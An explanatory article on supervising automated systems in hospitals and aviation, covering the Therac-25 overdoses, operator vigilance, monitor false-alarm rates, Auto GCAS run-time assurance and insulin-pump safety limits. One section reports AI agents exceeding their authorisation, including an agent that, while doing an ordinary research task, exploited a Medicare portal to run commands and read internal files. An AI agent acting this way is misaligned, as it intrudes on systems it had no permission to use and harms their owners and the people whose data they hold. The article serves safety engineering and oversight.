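# Supervising AI systems and robots that act in hospitals and other critical settings

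## How supervising a machine differs from programming it

Hospital machines now deliver drugs, carry supplies and recommend treatment, and people can keep them safe in two broad ways. Programming sets a machine's behavior in advance, through written code or training on examples. Supervision means watching and judging the machine's actions while it operates, with the power to stop or change them.

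A programmer has to anticipate situations. The programmer of an infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate, can write rules for an empty syringe or a blocked line, but only for conditions they thought of, and only in terms of what the pump's sensors measure. A supervisor has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular action should go ahead now for a particular patient. To do this well, the supervisor needs information that doesn't come from the machine and the power to veto the action. A nurse who reads the dose off the pump's own display can stop the pump but has no independent way to check the dose. An auditor who compares the pump's log with laboratory results a month later can check it, but too late to stop it.

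The supervisor can be a person or a monitoring layer, which is a component that checks the actions another component chooses and can block or replace them. The monitoring layer is also programmed in advance, but it counts as supervision because it is separate from the component it checks, ideally with its own sensors. Engineers can call it a pre-execution gate if it decides whether a command may start, or a run-time monitor if it checks conditions step by step while the machine acts. Either needs a fallback, a simple and trusted behaviour that takes over when a check fails. Aircraft designers have built whole control systems around this pairing of check and fallback, which is called run-time assurance.

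### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. In a later retelling, *Medical Devices*, Leveson cautions that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so there is only partial information about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software.

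Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machine, which accelerated electrons into a beam and had two treatment modes. For shallow tumours, it treated the patient with the electrons directly, and magnets swept the beam to spread it. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with some 100 times the current into a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable, which also had a third position with a mirror and a lamp for aiming, where the beam should never come on. The basic danger of this layout was that the strong beam could come on while the turntable was in the wrong position, and nothing would properly spread or absorb it before it reached the patient.

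On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented treatment unless the parts were in position. The computer only added convenience to hardware that could run without it. For the Therac-25, AECL used software for much of this work and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded residual programming errors. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but gave no justification for the number.

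The best-documented accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons, moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. The software took about that long to set the bending magnets, and a programming flaw made it register changes only during the first part of that time. One routine therefore positioned the turntable for the corrected entry, while another kept the beam settings for the original one. As far as Leveson and Turner could establish, no part of the software compared the two.

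The console displayed "verified" and then "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed 6 units of dose delivered out of 202 requested. Apparent underdoses were a common nuisance on this machine, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Based on later simulations, he received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later. Three weeks after his treatment, the same operator made the same quick correction for another man, who died within a month.

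The last accident, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different fault, and this time the software did have a check. While the machine waited to start, it ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, another routine checked the turntable. But the counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, and the full beam came on with the turntable still in the aiming position. AECL's measurements implied a dose of 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

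### What an independent check would have stopped

The Therac-20 had the protective hardware that the Therac-25 lacked. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it, and then not for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and that the Therac-20 contained the same bug. Its protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so an error that killed people on the Therac-25 was only a maintenance nuisance on the Therac-20. This is a single bug in two related machines, but it clearly shows that a check can stop a fault its designers know nothing about. The circuits worked because they tested the physical state of the machine, whatever had caused it.

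The repairs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually approved followed the same logic. As a pre-execution gate, AECL added a sensor that independently measured the turntable's position, and interlocks that kept the beam off when the turntable was in the aiming position or between positions. As a run-time monitor, it added a hardware circuit that cut the beam after a single excessively strong pulse. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. A consultant to the clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, where the second accident happened, had recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, but AECL did not fit one until after the sixth accident.

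Still, a check is only as independent as the readings it uses. The chambers that measured dose in the Therac-25 saturated under the concentrated beam and read low, so the console at Tyler showed an underdose. A second computer fed by the same chambers would have relied on the same false reading. In AECL's first repair plan, the new cut-off circuit also relied on these chambers, but when the turntable was in the aiming position, as it was at Yakima, no chamber was in the beam. An AECL manager maintained that the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima overdose. The FDA was less confident and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable.

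Even a perfect overdose cut-off would miss other faults. Clinics complained of problems that caused underdosing of 10 to 30 percent. An upper limit on dose can't prevent underdosing, which may allow a tumour to survive. A turntable interlock wouldn't block a wrong prescription that the operator had typed correctly. Similar gaps matter well beyond radiotherapy. Leveson and Turner note that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual and that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as a condition that nobody thought to mention. If the monitor's designers work from the same incomplete list of hazards as the controller's designers, the monitor will approve actions it should block.

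### The person as supervisor

The Therac-25 had a supervisor of a kind, the operator at the console. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, popularised the term supervisory control for this arrangement, in which a computer runs a process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, monitors its progress and intervenes when needed. He listed five functions for the person: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. Teaching the computer is programming, so his term is broader than supervision in the strict sense, which covers only monitoring and intervening.

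Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs. Both tasks are harder than they look. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect failures, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

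Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a year monitoring may no longer be skilled enough to take over easily. Operators in process plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant, but an emergency leaves no time for this. The operator therefore takes control with little recent practice and little current knowledge, when the process is behaving strangely and demands more skill than usual.

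A plant installs a computer because the computer can decide faster or better than a person, but then relies on a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer follows its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

The Therac-25 case strongly supports the first two arguments. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her instruction had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The "impossible task" argument seems to need a qualification, because a supervisor can sometimes judge a decision without reproducing it. For example, a simple sensor can detect whether a turntable is in the X-ray position, and this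 check requires no knowledge of how to plan radiotherapy. Bainbridge's objection applies where no such simple test exists, such as when a supervisor must judge whether a change of medicine suits a particular patient. The supervisor then needs nearly as much knowledge as the machine uses.

She also recommended that a system shut itself down when doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response can handle it. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. She added that automatic systems "should fail obviously", unlike a console that shows an underdose while the patient is being burned.

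### Before, during and after the action

Human checking can happen at three moments, and the Therac-25 illustrates the weakness of each.

Prior approval means a person must authorise each action before it takes effect. It can prevent harm altogether, but it delays every action. The Tyler operator gave her approval by pressing the key for "beam on", but her only information came from a screen generated by the software whose work she was approving.

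Under live supervision, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Operators sat outside the shielded treatment room and relied on a camera and an intercom. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Working equipment could not have prevented the first exposure, which lasted less than a second, but it might have prevented the second, because the patient was already getting up from the table to look for help when the operator pressed the key to proceed.

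In retrospective review, a person examines all or a sample of a machine's actions after they happen. This is too late to help the patient concerned, but it can help later ones if somebody has kept a record and passes the findings on. At the clinic in Marietta, Georgia, where the first overdose happened, the printout of treatment data was disabled, so the physicist could only estimate the dose afterwards. In January 1986, staff at Yakima reported a suspicious burn from the first of two overdoses there. AECL replied that there had apparently been no similar cases, although two other patients had already suffered overdoses and AECL had investigated one of those cases itself. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, carried out the review that finally exposed the fault. He sat down with the operator and practised her keystrokes until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will.

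The best time to supervise a task depends largely on recoverability, meaning how well people can notice a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and keep it small. An evening review is soon enough to correct a wrongly routed supply cart but too late for a faulty radiation pulse.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

Any check can miss a hazard by letting an unsafe action through, or raise a false alarm by blocking or flagging a safe one. How often each happens depends on the quality of the check and on how rare unsafe actions are. The effect of rarity is easy to underestimate.

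Suppose a machine proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them unsafe, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the unsafe actions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe ones. The monitor will catch 9 unsafe actions and wrongly flag about 200 safe ones.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 200 | about 209 |
| Passed | 1 | about 9,790 | about 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

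Only 9 of about 209 alarms are real, or roughly one in 23. If *p* is the share of actions that are unsafe, *s* the share of unsafe actions that the monitor catches and *f* the share of safe actions that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With 100 unsafe actions among the 10,000, about 31 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. With 10, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.09 percent for half of the alarms to be real.

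The consequences depend on what happens after an alarm. If the monitor blocks every flagged action, it stops about 200 safe ones, which may be trivial for a delivery but serious for a drug the patient needs. If a person reviews the alarms instead, they see about 22 false alarms for each real one and may well start to dismiss them, as the Therac-25 operators did. A reviewer who dismisses 3 of the 9 real alarms raises the number of missed hazards from 1 to 4. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, also makes the one unsafe action that the monitor passed look approved.

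If a second monitor of the same quality fails independently of the first, both miss only one unsafe action in a hundred. The expected number of missed hazards then drops from 1 to 0.1, while false alarms nearly double to about 396. But two monitors that read the same saturated dose chamber fail together, so the second adds no protection against that fault.

### Agents that reach systems without permission

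The question has become more pressing in 2026. A learned system such as a language model gets its behaviour from training on examples, so its developers cannot fully specify what it will do in a situation they did not foresee. AI agents, programs that use such models to pursue a goal by acting on computer systems, have also reached real systems without authorisation. Fortune (2026) reports that one group of agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hijacked a German wiki site, and that another launched cyberattacks against the AI company Hugging Face in July.

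Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a third case, involving a government health service, using emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

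Nobody had programmed the agent to break in, and its task was ordinary. No check before or during the run stopped it. OpenAI's security team found the breach afterwards by reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 29 days later, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

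Australia made the breach public on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records and said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said that the investigation would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that his government has since accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. It plans to require AI companies by law to report such incidents, and to create a regulator that can penalise them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they could still choose whether to notify anyone.

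## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a monitoring layer that takes over a fighter jet's controls when the jet is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force has used it on the F-16 since 2014. The untrusted controller in this case is the human pilot, whom the software can overrule for a few seconds.

The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots do this when they pass out because a hard turn drains blood from the brain, lose track of which way is up, or focus on a target for too long. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so the system must be allowed to take control of the aircraft.

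### How the system recovers an aircraft

Auto GCAS runs in the background throughout a flight. As Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, it uses the aircraft's position and velocity and a stored digital map of the terrain. It also needs a model of how the aircraft responds to its controls. The system uses these to repeatedly predict the path the jet would follow if a recovery began, and compares that path with the terrain. Even if the jet is heading for a hillside, the system waits until the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground, then takes control.

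The recovery is a fixed manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, describes it on its page *Auto GCAS* as a roll to wings-level followed by a pull of 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The system returns control to the pilot when the jet is clear of the terrain. The pilot can also override it.

How late the system can act depends largely on how hard the aircraft pulls up. At constant speed *v*, an aircraft that pulls *n* g out of a dive at angle *θ* loses a height of (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *θ*)/(*n* − 1)], where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, it loses about 135 metres with a 5 g pull and about 510 metres with a 2 g pull. In both cases, it loses more height while it rolls upright and builds up the pull.

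In one rescue, a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, the system began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (about 335 metres per second). The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery.

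### Why it waits until the last moment

Engineers rank the requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority, as "Do No Harm", "Do Not Interfere" and "Prevent Collisions", according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The first requirement means that the system must not create new dangers. For example, the FAA VAIL Project explains that if the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it should switch itself off, because a pull in the wrong direction could fly the aircraft into the ground. The system may miss some hazards as a result, but switching off keeps it from causing a crash.

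The second requirement explains why the monitor intervenes late. F-16 pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, so a monitor that pulled up early would spoil their attack runs and make them want to turn it off. LeClair and colleagues report that operators of small civilian aircraft often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too readily. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

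This requirement is very demanding because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 600 jets each make 150 flights a year and the system saves one jet a year. If it also took over needlessly on one flight in a thousand, pilots would experience 90 unwanted takeovers for each rescue. Waiting until the last possible moment to take over reduces unwanted takeovers, because a pilot who is diving on purpose will normally pull out before then, while an unconscious one won't. But it also leaves little room for error in the map, the position or the prediction.

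LeClair and colleagues separate two kinds of unwanted activation. A nuisance activation interrupts the flight but needs no quick response from the pilot. An erroneous activation that could cause a collision is a safety failure, and the pilot must be able to disconnect the system immediately. In a hospital, wrongly stopping a linen delivery is likewise a nuisance, but doing the same to a drug can injure a patient.

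### The service record

Before the system entered service, test pilots flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command. If those trials represented real flying, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 recoveries, using the usual 95 percent bound. But test pilots fly planned manoeuvres in jets that engineers watch closely, so the rate in service could differ.

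Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated government page, gives slightly lower figures of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

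Counting a save means judging what would have happened without Auto GCAS. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious close to the ground, but some pilots recover without the system. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 that lacked Auto GCAS, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that he came round after repeated radio calls from another pilot and landed safely. Live supervision by a person worked in this case, but only because the aircraft still had enough height.

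Other F-16 pilots have died in ground collisions since 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two deaths in November and December of that year, when the Air Force had just begun installing the system. A pilot in the Thunderbirds display team died in April 2018. Another F-16 pilot died in Michigan in December 2020, and investigators blamed his failure to recover from disorientation (U.S. Air Force, 2021). Each of these later crashes counts as a hazard the system missed only if the jet carried a working Auto GCAS.

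AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. The number of saves can't confirm this, because calculating a success rate also requires the number of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway. Lockheed Martin's figures also don't include how often the system took over needlessly. LeClair and colleagues say only that military users expect some nuisance activations, given the limits of the technology and the demands of combat flying. There is strong evidence that Auto GCAS has saved lives, but much less about how often it misses hazards or raises false alarms.

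Even so, air forces keep adopting it. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of jet. Older aircraft are harder to equip because the monitor needs a way to move the controls. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so installation requires new wiring, structural changes and a special flight computer.

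### The general design

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor and fallback keep an untrusted controller within safe limits. Much of the work on run-time assurance goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed so that engineers could safely upgrade control software while a system was running. New software might perform better but contain unknown faults, so a simpler, proven controller stayed ready to take over.

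*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a design in which a complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to breach a safety limit. If it is, a switch hands control to a verified safety controller, which in Auto GCAS performs the roll and pull. Engineers have to verify the monitor, switch and safety controller thoroughly, but these are much simpler than the complex controller. Monitors for hospital robots that take orders in plain language use the same idea.

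The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into an aviation standard, F3269. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft. ASTM (2021) approved the current edition, F3269-21, in July 2021, and its title refers to aircraft systems in general. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that included engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explained the reasons for the revision.

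Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance, in which engineers assess the risk of each component failing and show before flight that the aircraft meets its safety targets. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative for functions that are too complex for this approach or were not built to aerospace standards. Run-time assurance does not improve the function itself, so a poor controller that constantly triggers the fallback may be safe but not useful.

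### The rule for accepting an action

The monitor's decision can be stated as a rule about sets of states. A state is everything about the system that matters for what happens next, such as its position and speed. Let *S* be the set of safe states, for example those in which a cart touches nothing. Let *R* be the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system inside *S* from then on. Finally, let *F*(*x*, *u*) be all the states the system could pass through before the next check if it takes action *u* in state *x*, allowing for sensor errors and disturbances. The rule is:

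Accept *u* only if *F*(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *R*. Otherwise, start the fallback.

If the system starts in *R*, this rule keeps it safe indefinitely. An accepted action leads only to states in *R*, so the fallback is still available at the next check. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback takes over from a state where it is known to work. The proof does not depend on how the controller chose the action, so the controller can be untrusted.

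A safe next state is not enough. A cart moving at 1 metre per second, 10 centimetres from a wall, is still in *S* because it hasn't hit anything. But it can't stop in time, so it is outside *R*.

Suppose a hospital cart travels at *v* = 1 m/s, brakes at *a* = 0.5 m/s² and takes *t* = 0.2 seconds to start braking. The distance it needs to stop is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres.

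If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the cart can travel another 0.1 metres before the next check. The monitor should therefore let it continue at this speed only if it has at least 1.3 metres of clear floor. Suppose the cart has 2 metres of clear floor and its planner issues a command to speed up to 1.5 m/s. The cart can stop safely at its current speed, but at the new speed it would need 2.55 metres, so the monitor should block the command.

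### What the guarantee depends on

The proof is only as good as its assumptions about the sensors, the system and the fallback. Small changes to the cart example have large effects:

| Conditions | Clear distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.2 m |
| Sensor overstates the distance by 0.2 m | 1.4 m on the sensor's reading |
| Slippery floor halves the braking | 2.2 m |
| Person walks towards the cart at 1 m/s | 3.4 m |

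If the floor is slippery but the monitor still uses 1.2 metres, the cart will hit the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s, even though the monitor followed its rule correctly, because its model is wrong. Engineers can design for the most slippery floor and the largest sensor error, but the cart will then stop more often and block more corridors. The monitor also can't prevent every contact, since somebody can walk into a stopped cart.

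A Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed in January 2026 after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. The crash renewed calls to install the system faster. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that Auto GCAS could not have acted if the mission computer had failed, because it takes its data from that computer. If he is right, a single fault could have disabled both the pilot's instruments and the monitor meant to protect him, much as the Therac-25's saturated dose chambers would have given a second computer false readings.

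The assumption that there is a safe fallback is the hardest to meet in medicine. A cart can usually stop and wait until somebody arrives. An aircraft has to keep flying, so Auto GCAS only returns it to a safe path, and then somebody has to fly it. Some small aircraft have a more complete fallback, a certified emergency system that can land them automatically. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also describes designs that keep the most recently computed safe trajectory ready, so that the machine always has a fallback.

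A surgical robot that freezes halfway through an operation may leave a patient bleeding. The fallback might be for a surgeon to take over, and the surgeon's response time would then be the equivalent of the cart's 0.2-second delay. If the surgeon needs 20 seconds to respond, the robot should enter only states that the patient can tolerate for those 20 seconds plus the time the repair takes. Before the robot makes a cut, the monitor would have to confirm that the cut is in the right place and that the surgeon is ready and has the right instruments.

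For some tasks, no fallback may be good enough. The recoverable set is then empty, and the rule rejects every action, including the first. This formalizes Bainbridge's advice not to build such a process.

### Learned controllers

This design suits learned controllers because the proof does not depend on how the controller works. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposed placing a learned component inside a run-time assurance architecture. The component might still behave in ways its developers did not expect, but this should not affect safety.

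LeClair and colleagues went beyond the original Auto GCAS and flight-tested NASA software with a run-time assurance design on a small aircraft, using a commercially available autopilot. Over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, the software produced few nuisance activations and avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in it. The results are encouraging evidence for automatic recovery in civilian aircraft, though the trial was small and did not test whether a monitor can contain a learned controller.

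*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a related method, the control barrier function, to the VISTA F-16, a research jet that can run experimental control software. A control barrier function *h* measures how far a system is from the edge of its safe region. For the cart, *h* could be the clear distance minus the stopping distance. The monitor limits how fast *h* can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero at the edge. The rule is often written as d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*, where *k* is a positive constant. Far from an obstacle, the monitor allows almost any command. As the cart gets closer, the monitor changes the commands just enough to slow it down, which avoids sudden full braking.

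These methods help less when the learned component does the sensing. A monitor can reject a learned controller's bad steering command if it knows where the obstacles are, but if a learned vision system fails to detect a person, the monitor may judge a path that hits them to be safe. Researchers have therefore extended Simplex to collision avoidance when obstacle detection fails, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) further develops run-time assurance for autonomous systems. A hospital cart could reduce this risk with a simple laser scanner that measures distance to anything in its path, whether or not the vision system recognises it.

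## Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin delivery system measures a person's glucose every few minutes and adjusts their insulin without anyone approving each dose. Its main users are people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and can lead within hours to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose. Hypoglycaemia can leave a person confused or unconscious.

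Software does most of the supervising. The wearer, or a parent, can step in when an alarm sounds, and a clinic can review the records weeks later. But the wearer sleeps for about a third of the day, so the system has to be safe when nobody is watching it.

### How the loop works

A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading, usually every five minutes, to the controller, a program on the pump or a connected device. With each reading, the controller predicts glucose levels and calculates a dose, and the pump delivers the insulin through an infusion set, a thin tube that ends under the skin. Most systems adjust the basal supply, a steady background flow of insulin, but rely on the wearer to request a larger dose, called a bolus, before a meal.

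Insulin under the skin takes more than an hour to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. The controller therefore has to respond to the direction of glucose as well as its level. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* includes a simple formula for this:

insulin rate = *k* × (*e* + 90 × *r*) + basal + bolus

Here *e* is how far glucose is above its target, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and *r* is how fast it is rising, in mg/dL per minute. The constant *k* is the person's total daily insulin divided by 2,250. For someone who uses 45 units a day, *k* is 0.02. If their glucose is 60 mg/dL above target and rising by 1 mg/dL per minute, the formula adds 3 units an hour to the basal rate. If it is equally high but falling by 1 mg/dL per minute, the formula subtracts 0.6 units an hour.

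Commercial systems use more elaborate predictions. Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, has separate settings for sleep and exercise. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, the sleep setting increases basal insulin when predicted glucose is above 120 mg/dL. Exercise makes low glucose more likely, so the exercise setting aims for 140 to 160 mg/dL. It suspends basal insulin if predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL.

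### The safety layer

A pump can add insulin but can't remove it. After an overdose, the system can only withhold further insulin, and if that isn't enough, the person has to eat sugar. The safety layer, which does the job of the monitor and fallback in run-time assurance, therefore has to act well before glucose is low.

The simplest protection is a cap on the dose rate. The research controller in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* can deliver at most four times the basal rate during the day. This prevents a single extreme dose, but a run of fairly high doses can still add up to an overdose. Many designs therefore also limit active insulin, the estimated amount the body has received but not yet used. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) describes such a layer, which keeps the controller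 from overreacting to high glucose.

Other protections respond to low glucose and lost data. Medtronic software suspends insulin when glucose falls below a threshold or the software predicts that it will, according to a summary on the site of Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA documents. If the Omnipod 5 system gets no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the preset basal rate, according to another summary on the site. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives.

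Neither fallback is safe indefinitely. A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours may develop ketoacidosis, and a preset basal rate can be too high for someone who has just exercised or skipped a meal. The fallbacks give a person time to respond, so the alarms are part of the safety layer. In February 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared Medtronic low-glucose software that has no display of its own, so every alert has to reach the wearer through the pump or a phone app. A wearer whose phone is silent or in another room could miss a correct alert.

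### A dose that the safety layer reduces

The pregnancy controller's formulas show how the limits work together. The controller first estimates how much active insulin would bring glucose down to a reference level:

required insulin = (glucose − reference level) / correction factor

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose. If the required insulin exceeds the active insulin, the controller may deliver the difference plus the normal basal dose. Otherwise, it may deliver at most the basal dose.

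Suppose a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL, the reference level is 120 and one unit lowers their glucose by 50. They need (220 − 120) / 50 = 2.0 units. They already have 1.8 units active from an earlier bolus, and their basal dose is 0.1 units every five minutes. The controller requests 0.6 units. The rate cap allows 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 units and the active-insulin limit allows 2.0 − 1.8 + 0.1 = 0.3 units, so the pump delivers 0.3 units.

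The saving looks trivial, but insulin acts slowly, so glucose may barely change over the next half hour. A badly tuned controller might request 0.6 units six times in a row. If we ignore the small amount of insulin the body uses in that time, the results would be:

| Limits in force | Active insulin after six doses | Eventual glucose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 units | below zero on paper |
| Rate cap only | 3.6 units | 40 mg/dL |
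| Rate cap and active-insulin limit | 2.0 units | 120 mg/dL |

With no limits, the pump would deliver enough insulin to lower glucose by 240 mg/dL, which is more than the person's current level. The rate cap alone would still leave them with severe hypoglycaemia. The active-insulin limit allows one slightly larger dose and then holds the pump to the basal rate until glucose changes or the body uses some of the insulin.

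This protection depends on the glucose reading. If the sensor reads 220 mg/dL when the person's glucose is really 170, the limit still allows 2.0 active units and their glucose falls to about 70. The limit also depends on a correct record of past doses. If the person has injected insulin with a pen, the estimate of active insulin is too low and the pump may deliver too much. If the infusion set has leaked, the estimate is too high and the limit may hold back insulin the person needs.

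Even when the glucose readings are right, a strict limit on active insulin can leave a person with too little after a meal. People need much more active insulin after a large meal than they do overnight, so a limit suited to the night would keep their glucose high for hours. Bertachi and colleagues therefore proposed adjusting the limit in real time, with different rules for fasting and for the period after meals.

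### How well it works

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports the main trial of Control-IQ, which enrolled 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven American university centres. The trial randomly assigned 112 of them to Control-IQ and 56 to an insulin pump with a glucose monitor but no automatic adjustment. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

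Time in range rose from 61 to 71 percent with Control-IQ and stayed at 59 percent in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL fell by 13 minutes a day relative to the control group, so the improvement did not come with more time at dangerously low glucose levels. The benefit was largest around 5 a.m., when most people were asleep and couldn't adjust their own insulin.

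The trial is strong evidence that automatic dosing improves glucose control, but it was too small to measure rare harms. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only about 56 person-years of use in the Control-IQ group, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about one case per 19 person-years. The control pumps lacked automatic suspension for predicted low glucose, so the trial can't show how much of the reduction in low glucose came from suspension alone.

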